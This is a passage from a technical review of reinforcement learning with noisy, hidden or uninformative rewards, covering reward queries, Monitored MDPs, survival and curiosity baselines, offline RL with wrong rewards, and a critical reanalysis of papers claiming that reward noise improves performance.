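Random rewards make it harder to judge a query's value. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.7 or 0.2, and otherwise 0, and the agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that the probability is 0.7. Observing one reward of 1 from B raises the agent's estimate of B's average from 0.3 to 0.43, still below A's 0.5. One query can't change its choice, so an agent that values queries one at a time would never query. But two rewards of 1 in a row raise the estimate to 0.58. With 1,000 pulls left, querying once, and again only if the first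 query shows a reward of 1, is worthwhile if each query costs less than about 7.5.

Agents that explore by optimism, trying whatever might turn out best, have no reason to query, because pulling an arm and querying its reward always earns c less than pulling the same arm without querying. In an ordinary bandit, an agent comparing two similar arms loses only the small difference between them when it pulls the worse one, but here it also loses c for every query. The lowest achievable worst-case regret therefore grows with the number of pulls n as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, that is 464 instead of 100 for 10,000 pulls.

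Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule that looks several queries ahead. The agent estimates how many queries, m, it would take to raise the second-best arm's estimated average to the best arm's. It queries only if the total cost, cm, is less than α times the regret it expects from committing to the best arm now, where the experimenter chooses α. In tests with 10,000 pulls and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two costs.

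### Which states are worth a query

In a task with many states, some rewards are not worth knowing because the agent collects them whatever it does. The opening position in chess occurs once in every game, so learning its reward cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a task shaped like a long Y, in which the agent walks down a corridor and chooses between two ends. Only the rewards at those ends are worth querying.

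Their method estimates how much the agent's return per episode would rise if it knew the reward for a given state and action. It then sets the number of queries to

N = k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing the reward) / c,

where k controls how eagerly the agent queries. If k = 1 and the information is worth 0.1 per episode, an agent with 1,000 episodes left and a query cost of 10 should query 10 times.

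In the long Y, this method did better than methods that queried every state equally often. On a simple chain of states with a reward only at the end, it earned higher returns, but its query costs were so high that it did worse overall. When the cost per query was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain. These agents knew in advance where each action led, which makes the value of a query much easier to estimate than it would be for DQN or PPO.

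Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treated the agent's beliefs about the rewards as part of the state. Querying a reward is then an action that changes this state, and the agent can plan several queries ahead by searching through possible sequences.

### Monitored MDPs

A robot may have to walk to a room with a working sensor, or wait until its owner comes home, before it can observe a reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases with two linked Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. In a Monitored MDP, one process is the environment and the other is the monitor, which determines what the agent observes.

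1. The agent observes the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each.
2. The environment produces a true reward, and the monitor produces a reward of its own, often a cost such as -0.2.
3. The agent always observes the monitor's reward. In place of the environment's reward, it receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward is not visible.
4. The agent's score is the discounted sum of both rewards, including those it never saw.

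Recording ⊥ as 0 is much more harmful here than in the experiments with randomly dropped rewards, because the agent can influence which rewards it sees. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can choose at each step, without penalty, whether to see the reward. Moving from B to A gives a reward of -10 and moving back gives 2, while moving from B to C gives -1 and moving back gives 1. The best policy is to move between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. An agent that records missing rewards as 0 will look only when it moves from A to B. It then estimates that each round trip between A and B earns 2, although the true total is -8. Clipping rewards to the range from -1 to 1 also hides the difference between the two round trips, because both then appear to earn 0.

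Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling unobserved rewards (⊥) in Q-learning on a nine-cell grid with a goal worth 1. In the Simple and Penalty versions, the agent can see the reward at any step by giving up 0.2. Penalty also has cells that subtract 10. The Button version has the same penalty cells and a button in the grid that turns monitoring on or off. Each step with monitoring on subtracts 0.2. The table shows the versions in which each method learned the best policy. The results were the same in all 100 runs.

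| Treatment of a missing reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it as 0 | no | no | no |
| Skip the update | no | no | no |
| Separate Q tables, highest sum | yes | yes | no |
| Separate Q tables, environment first | yes | yes | no |
| Predict it with a reward model | yes | yes | yes |

The agents that recorded unseen rewards as 0 crossed penalty cells without monitoring, then gave up 0.2 in reward to see the reward at the goal. Those that skipped updates when the reward was unseen learned values only for monitored steps, so they kept monitoring and losing reward. Agents with separate value tables for the environment's and the monitor's rewards learned to avoid unseen penalties. But in the Button version, the safe route had the highest value in one table and the quickest way to end the episode had the highest value in the other, and in one corner the sum of the two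 values was highest for walking into the wall.

The reward model is a table of the average reward the agent has seen for each environment state and action. It resembles the reward estimator but leaves out missing rewards, so they do not pull its averages towards 0. The agent uses these averages whether or not monitoring is on. Parisi and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy in small tasks if the agent keeps visiting every state, can see every reward under some conditions, and never sees a false one. When the rewards were slightly noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast as one using this method.

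### Rewards that are hard or impossible to see

A reward model is of little use if the agent never goes where it can see the rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for both coins. Because it doesn't press the button, it never sees a reward that would correct those estimates, and it takes the nearer coin every time.

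Their agent separates exploration from its reward estimates. It regularly travels to the state and action it has tried least often, following a policy learned only from where its actions lead. The number of visits it requires grows with the logarithm of time, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its steps. In small grid tasks with 100 seeds each, only this agent found the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. Some of the others often failed even when the monitor only hid nonzero rewards half the time. Those agents also used reward models, so a reward model is not enough without good exploration.

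Some rewards may never be visible, and then no amount of exploration can show which policy is best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has not seen. This keeps the agent away from unseen dangers but also discourages it from looking for rewards it could see, so the method reserves some episodes for finding unseen rewards.

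The proven limit on the number of poor decisions grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance falls from 100% to 5%, the limit rises twentyfold. In a grid test with a 5% chance of seeing a reward, the agent still learned the best cautious policy, and it needed 30% fewer steps when it was told in advance how the monitor worked. Across 48 benchmark tasks, it outperformed the exploration method from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 and matched it in the other five. But it counts visits to individual states, so it can't handle Atari images without changes.

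### A deep agent with a reward model

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, moved from tabular methods to DQN. Their agent waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for watering the floor. It also loses 0.2 for each step on which it monitors the reward. Over ten seeds, DQN with a reward network came close to the best possible return and soon stopped monitoring. DQN kept monitoring at every step when it recorded missing rewards as 0, and whenever it watered a plant when it skipped updates with missing rewards.

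A network can also predict rewards in places where the agent never sees any. When only the left half of the room was monitored, the agent still watered plants properly in both halves, and the reward network's squared error was almost the same on both sides. A table could not have predicted rewards in the unmonitored half, because it would have no entries there.

The same ability failed when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which carried a penalty of 1 for watering. The agent had never seen this penalty and watered cacti about as often as plants. The reward network's squared error was over two billion times as large in the unmonitored half as in the monitored one. The ratio is this large mainly because the network's predictions in the monitored half were almost perfect, so the error could not be detected from the network's fit to visible rewards.

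To make the agent more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting weights. They repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy on the five, or the one, where it did worst. In a garden with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the cautious policies watered three of the unfamiliar types 44% to 81% less often than the agent with a single reward network, and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. Using only the worst network instead of the worst five made little difference for two of the three types, so much of the improvement may have come from having many networks rather than from caution.

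## Good scores with little or no informative reward

An agent can score well without a useful reward if other features of the task lead it toward the right behavior. In Hopper with noise of σ = 0.4, Romoff and colleagues' PPO agent scored 844 and kept 45% of its lead over random play. But a robot that only stands still scores about 1,000 over a full episode. If PPO could learn to stand from a constant reward of 1 per step, it would outscore the noisy run without any information about speed. The score of 844 would then be weak evidence of how well the agent coped with noise.

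Random play is therefore too weak a baseline for measuring tolerance to noisy rewards. The baseline needs to be the same agent trained for just as long on an uninformative reward. Researchers have run such controls mostly to study exploration, imitation or overfitting.

### What the end of an episode reveals

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 until the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, a policy that survives for T steps has a discounted return of

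(1 − 0.99^T)/(1 − 0.99),

which is 39.5 for 50 steps and 99.3 for 500. The agent learns to survive, although all the rewards are identical. In CartPole, this constant is the true reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that it is also enough for a high score in Breakout, where a player who keeps the ball in play keeps breaking bricks.

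The useful information here comes from the end of the episode. An agent normally counts no value after the last step, so dying cuts off all further rewards. Burda and colleagues removed this signal by treating the start of the next game as the state that follows death. The target is then r + γV(s′) at every step, and a constant reward of 1 gives every state a value of 100. Dying therefore doesn't reduce the agent's expected return, so the agent can't learn anything from the constant reward.

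Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, measured how well an agent scores when it is rewarded only for surviving and can see when episodes end. They gave it a small constant reward at every step of 57 Atari games. The table compares this agent with one that learned from true rewards by the same method, n-step Q-learning, and with their own agent, VISR. VISR draws a random goal and receives a reward when a second network can predict that goal from the states VISR reaches. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and human play at 100.

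| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above random play | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 0.3 | 41 | 28 | 8 |
| VISR, no game rewards | 3.8 | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| True reward, 10 million steps | 6.8 | 29 | 43 | 5 |

With the constant reward, the agent reached human level in more games than with the true reward, though it may have trained for much longer, since VISR's reward-free phase lasted 250 million steps. In 29 games, the agent with the constant reward did no better than random play. Survival is therefore a strong baseline in a few Atari games but useless in about half of them.

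### Playing out of curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents generated their own reward and received neither the game's rewards nor any signal that an episode had ended.

1. A network turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features.
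2. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action.
3. The squared error of this prediction is the reward.
4. PPO trains on that reward, while the second network learns to predict better.

The agent earns a high reward for anything it can't yet predict, and the reward fades as the event becomes familiar. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, but predicting features from a random, untrained network worked well enough. With those features, the agent beat random play in 67% to 70% of the Atari games, depending on how Burda and colleagues counted. With features trained to reveal which action the agent had taken, it did so in 71% to 75%.

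Breakout was one of the successes. Each hit removes a brick and leaves a more complicated pattern, so the agent has a reason to keep hitting bricks, which also earns points. Losing its last life resets the wall to a pattern too familiar to be interesting, so the agent avoided dying even without a signal that the game had ended. Burda and colleagues suggest that such results are common because game designers reward players with new scenes as they progress. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

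In Pong, the novelty-seeking agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was prolonging rallies rather than winning them. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke down. The agent failed at Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In some games it did worse than random play, either because exploring has little to do with scoring there or because it explored poorly.

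Randomness can also mislead agents driven by curiosity. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Because the picture stayed unpredictable, an agent that combined curiosity with a reward at the exit learned drastically more slowly than without the television.

These scores are not a control for ordinary A2C or PPO, because prediction error depends on what the agent does and is therefore an informative reward, even though the game doesn't define it. Romoff and colleagues' A2C agent had no curiosity bonus, and strong noise ruined its play in Breakout, a game where curiosity alone can raise the score. The curiosity results do show that a rising score in Breakout need not come from the game's rewards. Noise that happened to encourage exploration could have a similar effect.

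### Later Atari results and hidden sources of reward

An agent that plays from pixels can also get reward information from the score, which most Atari games display. *Mega-Reward* (2019) later prevented this by masking the score when it trained agents on 18 games with only self-generated rewards. It then compared the agents with human professionals and with PPO trained on the games' rewards.

But some of the best-known "unsupervised" scores depend on game rewards. Hansen and colleagues gave VISR 250 million steps without these rewards, then 100,000 steps with them. The best version then reached human level in 12 games, compared with seven before, and its mean score was 109% instead of 50%. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) also used long reward-free training followed by a short phase with rewards. Its final scores measure how quickly an agent adapts to a reward, so they can't serve as a reward-free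 baseline.

### Wrong rewards in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try actions itself. In this setting, an agent trained with an uninformative reward can be surprisingly hard to outperform.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in common datasets with zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows returns for AWR, which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy and "random" data from an untrained one.

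| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | -49 | -48 | -286 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | -286 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |

The degradation is the gap between the true-reward score and the best of the other three, divided by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst of those three. Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20% to choose datasets on which the reward matters. In Maze2D, the recorded agent travels between random places, so only the reward identifies which place is the goal. In the medium HalfCheetah data, copying the recorded runner is almost enough for a good score. With zero rewards, AWR weights all actions equally and becomes pure imitation.

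In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained on wrong rewards can still do much better than the behaviour in their training data. The wrong rewards were zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The team tested five offline methods on 15 datasets from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and on 15 robot-arm tasks, with ten seeds per setting. The next table gives scores for one method, ATAC, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

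| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

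On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards beat the true one, and all beat imitation by about 40 points.

### Why a pessimistic agent survives

An offline agent can't test unfamiliar actions, so most offline methods are pessimistic and assign low values to actions that are rare or absent in the data. A simple version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain the action in a given state. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the observed reward among policies that, in the long run, stay within the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the agent will do well whatever the observed reward is.

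Suppose the observed reward is -1 at every step and γ = 0.99. Staying up forever has a discounted return of -100, while falling after 50 steps has a return of -39.5. An agent that gathers its own data would learn to fall, just as agents in CartPole learned to drop the pole. Li and colleagues' agents never saw a fall, because the researchers removed those steps from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. ATAC's settings allow it to value the unknown at as little as twice the worst possible return, here -200. At that value, falling after 50 steps is worth

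-39.5 − 0.605 × 200 = -160.5,

and staying up is the better choice.

An agent can stay upright without running well, so it must learn to run well from the data. In the medium Hopper data, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that only tries to stay within such data as long as possible will pick up the behaviour of the best episodes. Expert data help in a different way, because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

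### When the survival instinct fails

Every recorded HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good running from bad. With wrong rewards, ATAC at best roughly matched imitation on most of these datasets. On the mixture of medium and expert data, where many different policies survive, it scored more than 20 points below imitation.

Diverse data weaken the effect too. The medium-replay data contain steps from many stages of training, so an agent can behave in many different ways and still stay within the data. On Hopper, ATAC trained on these data scored 101.5 with the true reward but only 48.1 with reversed rewards. Broad data thus let an agent score higher with a good reward but also make it more dependent on that reward.

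The method matters as well, but some of the published differences between true and zero rewards come from removing the falls from the data. On the medium Walker2d data, an offline method called CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. It scored only 2.1 with the true reward once Li and colleagues removed the falls, so the missing steps caused the drop. On random Hopper data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero rewards. With the true reward and the falls removed, it scored 18.8, so removing the falls explains most of this surprising gain.

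The agents also had some indirect help from the true reward. Li and colleagues tuned each method's degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and kind of reward, based on the resulting scores, which someone with only zero rewards could not do. The exception was the Decision Transformer, which has no setting for pessimism.

In the robot-arm tasks, ATAC's success with wrong rewards depended on how the recordings ended. Li and colleagues marked an episode as ended when the arm reached the goal, and the agent treats such an ending as surviving indefinitely. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and in 83% to 92% with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. In another insertion task, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the true reward but only 36% with zero rewards. If successful episodes had not ended early, all recordings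 would have lasted 500 steps, and Li and colleagues would not expect the data to favour success in general.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these wrong rewards to screen datasets. It trains an agent on all three and treats a dataset as unsuitable for comparing learned rewards if the agent still scores well. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same mechanism in a proof. Because pessimism keeps the policy within the data, one part of the paper's error bound depends only on which steps the dataset covers, not on how those steps' rewards are labeled.

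The DQN, A2C and PPO agents in the noise experiments have none of this protection, because they gather their own data and can discover whatever behaviour scores well under the wrong reward. PPO, for example, had negative returns in Walker2d under Liu and colleagues' perturbation.

### Random rewards that an agent can memorise

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents that gather their own data can learn an arbitrary reward. They divided the states of each task into three bins, for instance by pole angle in CartPole. With probability p, they multiplied all rewards in a bin by a random number between -1 and 1. Each starting state had its own fixed multipliers. The researchers trained agents from either one starting state or 100 and scored them on the true reward.

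The agents learned the random reward when there was one starting state, but with 100 starting states they mostly ignored it and learned the true reward until p reached 1, when performance in CartPole collapsed. PPO gave similar results in Thrower, in which a robot arm throws a ball at a target.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's limited capacity to memorise 100 random rewards. Averaging probably contributes too. Across many starting states, the random multipliers average to zero, so the average reward in each bin is (1 − p)r, just as when rewards are dropped. At p = 1, none of the true signal remains. With a single starting state, the multipliers never change, so, like a faulty sensor's error, they don't average out.

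CartPole is again a misleading test because, as Zhang and colleagues note, any policy that finds a positive reward and prolongs the episode also does well on the original task. Even at p = 1, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of three multipliers is positive, so an agent can get a good true score from an entirely random reward.

A larger network can memorise far more. In a task where the agent uncovered parts of a handwritten digit and had to name it, a large image network trained with random labels learned all 10,000 training images perfectly but could not generalise to new ones. Varied starting states matter even with the ordinary reward. On new throws, PPO scored -101 after training from one starting state, -53 after five and -50 after 100. Memorisation can therefore look like tolerance of noise when an agent is trained and tested from the same few states.

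### A control for noise experiments

A noise experiment can build these checks in as follows.

1. Train the agent on the true reward and on the noisy reward, with the same number of steps, starting states and treatment of episode ends.
2. Train it with every reward set to zero. Leave any built-in bonus in place, such as SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions, because the noisy run has it too.
3. Train it on a constant equal to the average reward of the clean run. If the noise shifts the average, train it on the shifted average as well.
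4. Train it on shuffled rewards. At each step, draw a reward at random from those recorded in the clean run, regardless of the state and action. This preserves the size and spread of the rewards but removes their connection to behaviour.
5. Score every agent on the true reward from new starting states, and let B be the best score among the uninformative runs and the random policy.

The share of reward-dependent performance that survives the noise is then

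(noisy score − B) / (clean score − B).

A score under noisy reward is evidence of tolerance only if it is higher than the score agents reach with uninformative reward. The uninformative runs need as much tuning as the others, or this baseline will be too low.

If PPO learned to stand still in Hopper from a constant reward, B would be 1,000, and plain PPO's score of 844 at σ = 0.4 would show no tolerance of noise. With Romoff and colleagues' reward estimator, PPO scored 1,580 under the same noise and 1,832 without noise. With a B of 1,000, it would have kept 70% of its reward-dependent performance, compared with 86% if random play were the baseline. In HalfCheetah, a constant reward can't favour survival, so B is probably close to the random policy's score.

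The ratio is unstable when the clean score barely exceeds B, and Shin and colleagues' 20% threshold is a reasonable cutoff. On the medium Hopper data, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and 94.0 with zero rewards, so no score it could reach with noisy rewards would show that it tolerates noise on that data.

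## When noise in the reward improves performance

Some agents trained on a noisy reward score higher on the true reward than agents trained on the true reward. Chen and colleagues found this with PPO in Hopper, and several researchers have added noise on purpose. Noise may help an agent explore, but the same result can appear when the run with the true reward is unlucky or poorly tuned.

### Noise that fades during training

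Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, added Gaussian noise to every reward early in training and then withdrew it. At step t, the noise level of their method, RRP, is

σ(t) = σ₀(1 − t/λT)

until it reaches zero, where T is the length of training and λ the share of training with noise. With their standard settings, σ₀ = 1 and λ = 0.3, the agent learns from the true reward for the last 70% of training.

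Ma and colleagues begin their argument for the method by considering a single update. Random errors in the targets push the network's outputs for different inputs in different directions, which spreads the outputs out without changing their expected average. They conclude that the policy also becomes more varied, and that the agent therefore visits a more varied set of states.

That conclusion does not follow in general, because a policy can differ more from state to state and still be less random within each state. The proof for DQN uses a policy that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). If two actions have equal estimates, this policy picks each half of the time. If noise makes the estimates differ by 1, it picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time.

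The experiments are stronger evidence. They cover nine tasks with simulated runners, robot arms and robot hands. Each task has a dense version, which rewards progress, and a sparse version, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot meets a goal and 0 otherwise. In the sparse version of CheetahFar, for example, the robot earns nothing until it has moved 5 units forward. The table shows three of the tasks. ExploRS, a more elaborate exploration method, learns an additional reward and combines it with a bonus for exploring.

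| Task | SAC | SAC with RRP | PPO | PPO with RRP | ExploRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheetahFar, sparse | 4.8 | 124.0 | 22.4 | 101.4 | 120.6 |
| RobotPush, sparse | 0.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 78.0 |
| HandEgg, sparse | 0.6 | 74.2 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| CheetahFar, dense | 291 | 583 | 298 | 487 | 402 |
| RobotPush, dense | 13.4 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| HandEgg, dense | 48.9 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

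RRP improved both SAC and PPO in all 18 settings, with the largest gains where the agent without RRP learned almost nothing. ExploRS scored higher than SAC with RRP in 15 of the 18 settings, but it requires extra networks, while RRP requires only one random number per step.

Ma and colleagues trained each agent with five seeds, but the spreads in their results table come from 100 tests of the final models. Many of these spreads are 0.00, and four in the appendix are infinite, so they are a poor measure of how much the seeds differed. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why both agents improved in every setting.

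The clearest sign of better exploration comes from Mountain Car. Ma and colleagues used a version in which the car receives a reward of 1 at the top of the hill and a penalty for using force, and they recorded where the car went during training. Plain SAC soon learned to apply no force and stayed near the bottom, while SAC with RRP covered more of the valley and found the top.

RRP's noise was strong. For comparison, Romoff and colleagues' A2C agent lost most of its lead over random play in Atari at σ = 0.3, though that noise lasted throughout training. Changing RRP's initial variance from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 usually made little difference to final scores, but in the sparse version of RobotSlide, PPO scored 17.8 with a variance of 1, 5.0 with 0.5 and 9.7 with 1.5.

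### Random bonuses instead of curiosity

Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (Aenugu, 2020) examines how much of the benefit comes from rewarding novelty and how much from simply disturbing the reward. In the main test, PPO received a random bonus between 0 and 0.1 on about half of all steps, regardless of state.

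PPO with random bonuses beat ordinary PPO in 23 of 47 Atari games, about the number expected by chance. It did much better in some games and much worse in others.

| Game | PPO | PPO with random bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Up'n Down | 95,445 | 311,426 |
| Frostbite | 314 | 1,065 |
| Beam Rider | 1,590 | 3,812 |
| Chopper Command | 3,516 | 707 |
| Kangaroo | 9,929 | 207 |

Some of these differences could come from the software, because the baseline scores are from the paper that introduced PPO and Aenugu used a different program. A second test, with an actor-critic agent called ACKTR, compared the average of three runs with bonuses to a single run without them. The bonuses helped in 16 of 33 games.

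These bonuses also have a positive mean. If they are evenly spread between 0 and 0.1, they add 0.025 per step on average. With γ = 0.99, this raises the discounted return of an agent that stays alive by up to 2.5, more than two clipped points. A constant bonus of 0.025 would separate this reward for survival from the effect of randomness, but Aenugu did not test one. In HalfCheetah, where episodes always run to full length, smaller bonuses of up to 0.01 still seemed to help. Two of the five seeds scored more than twice the baseline.

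Aenugu did not compare random bonuses with novelty bonuses and named this as a major limitation. Ma and colleagues later made a similar comparison using zero-mean noise (RRP). Their baselines included random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states where a network's predictions are poor. SAC with RRP scored higher than RND in six of the nine sparse tasks but in only three of the nine dense ones. Random noise can therefore match a novelty bonus in some tasks, so comparing such a bonus only with a plain agent may overstate how much novelty helps.

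### Noise against the boring areas trap

Noise can also counteract a bias towards actions with steady rewards. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) describes a "boring areas trap" in Q-learning. In its example, the step size is 0.05, and the left arm of a bandit always gives 0, while the right arm gives 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5.

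If the agent estimates each arm's average reward, its estimate for the right arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Eventually, a run of bad rewards pushes that estimate below 0 and the agent switches to the left arm. The left arm's estimate never changes, so the agent stays there and no longer receives the rewards that would correct its mistake. All 100 simulated agents settled on the left arm, although they initially preferred the right one and explored at random early on.

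The published update rule also adds discounted future value to each target. Under that rule, the left arm's estimate would keep shrinking until the agent returned to the right arm. The reported trap is therefore more consistent with estimates of immediate reward alone than with the published rule.

Vivanti and colleagues' remedy adds the most noise where rewards vary least:

1. The agent sorts its steps into bins by how much each reward changed its estimates.
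2. It measures the standard deviation S_b of the rewards in each bin b.
3. From then on, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(S_max² − S_b²) to rewards in that bin, where S_max is the largest of these values.

In the example, the method adds noise of about 2.5 to the left arm and almost none to the right. The left arm's estimate now fluctuates too, so an agent that has switched to the left arm by mistake can switch back. Most agents ended up on the right arm. Vivanti and colleagues also report that the method improved DQN in a driving simulator.

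A smaller step size would also prevent the trap. With a step size of 0.005, the right arm's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125 and would have to fall by eight standard deviations to reach 0. Vivanti and colleagues object that small steps slow learning. Continued exploration would also ensure that the agent keeps receiving rewards from the right arm. The added noise thus fixes a weakness of one particular setup, but the example does not show that it works better than these simpler fixes.

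The idea that noise in the reward can improve performance came from an experiment with people, which *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (2021) describes. Participants repeatedly chose between an option that paid more immediately and one that paid more in the long run. A little noise in the payments improved their choices, but a lot made them worse.

### The best of 90 noise settings

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO, SAC and TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks with 15 kinds of noise in the rewards, observations or episode lengths. They applied each kind at six rates, from 1% of steps or episodes to all of them. They used ten seeds per setting for PPO and five for SAC and TD3. They trained all agents for a million steps and ran the final test without noise.

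The paper's main table compares the best of the 90 noise settings for each agent and task with a single noise-free baseline. PPO in Walker2d gains the most, rising 90% from 1,806 to 3,425. That noise setting multiplied 5% of the rewards by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Averages over the full results lead to a different conclusion.

| Reward noise, PPO in Walker2d | Average score over the six rates |
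|---|---|
| None | 1,806 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.001 | 2,219 |
| Uniform, between -0.001 and 0.001 | 2,480 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2,424 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 | 2,504 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2 | 2,639 |

Uniform noise of at most 0.001 gives PPO about the same score as Gaussian noise with σ = 1, but the size of the noise should matter if it helped by making PPO explore. The simplest explanation is that the clean runs were unlucky and PPO's usual score in this task is closer to 2,450, the average of all 30 settings with reward noise. Scores differ so much between seeds that an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 460. The best of 30 such averages would then be about 3,400 by chance alone, almost exactly the published best.

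The smallest noise, Gaussian with σ = 0.001, also had contradictory effects. It improved SAC in all five tasks, by 15.7% on average, when added to 5% of rewards, but made TD3 worse in all five, by 34.3% on average, when added to 10%. SAC earned about 9.5 per step in HalfCheetah, so noise this small could hardly have changed what the agent learned about good and bad actions. But it does change the exact numbers in each update, and these small differences can grow until the result changes as much as it would with another seed.

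### PPO's higher score in Hopper

In Chen and colleagues' Hopper experiments, PPO scored higher at all three levels of Gaussian reward noise than with clean rewards, so the improvement does not depend on choosing the best of many noise settings. They suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore, but their other Hopper scores point to a different explanation.

| Rewards | Agent | Hopper score |
|---|---|---|
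| Clean | PPO | 2,123 |
| Gaussian noise | PPO | 2,699 |
| Random replacement, -1 to 1 | PPO | 2,744 |
| Clean | PPO with reward estimator | 2,689 |
| Clean | PPO with distributional critic, bins estimated | 2,754 |

The last two agents reached about 2,700 without added noise. Small errors in their predicted rewards might help in the same way as noise, but the clean PPO score is the only one in the table that differs clearly from the rest, and every apparent gain depends on it. If that score is low by chance, or because PPO's settings suit exact rewards poorly, that would explain the whole pattern. Running PPO again on clean rewards with other seeds and a few learning rates would be the easiest way to check.

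Khraishi and Okhrati's runs only weakly support a benefit from noise in Hopper. PPO's score rose from 1,470 to 1,878 when they added noise of σ = 1 to every reward. When they added the same noise to 1% to 50% of rewards, PPO scored between 856 and 1,413, below its score without noise.

Noise can also act like a lower learning rate, because PPO implementations commonly rescale the learning signal in each batch to a fixed spread. If noise contributes as much variance as the true signal, rescaling shrinks the true signal to about 71% of the size it would have without noise. An agent whose learning rate was too high may then train more steadily, though lowering the learning rate could provide the same benefit without noise.

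In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on surrogate rewards sometimes outscored agents trained on the true rewards, and Chen and colleagues cite this as an example of noise improving performance. Training on surrogate rewards does amount to training with zero-mean noise, but the evidence that the noise helped is weak. Wang and colleagues averaged only three runs for each Atari score, and CartPole's score cap leaves little room for improvement.

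### Why it matters how long noise lasts

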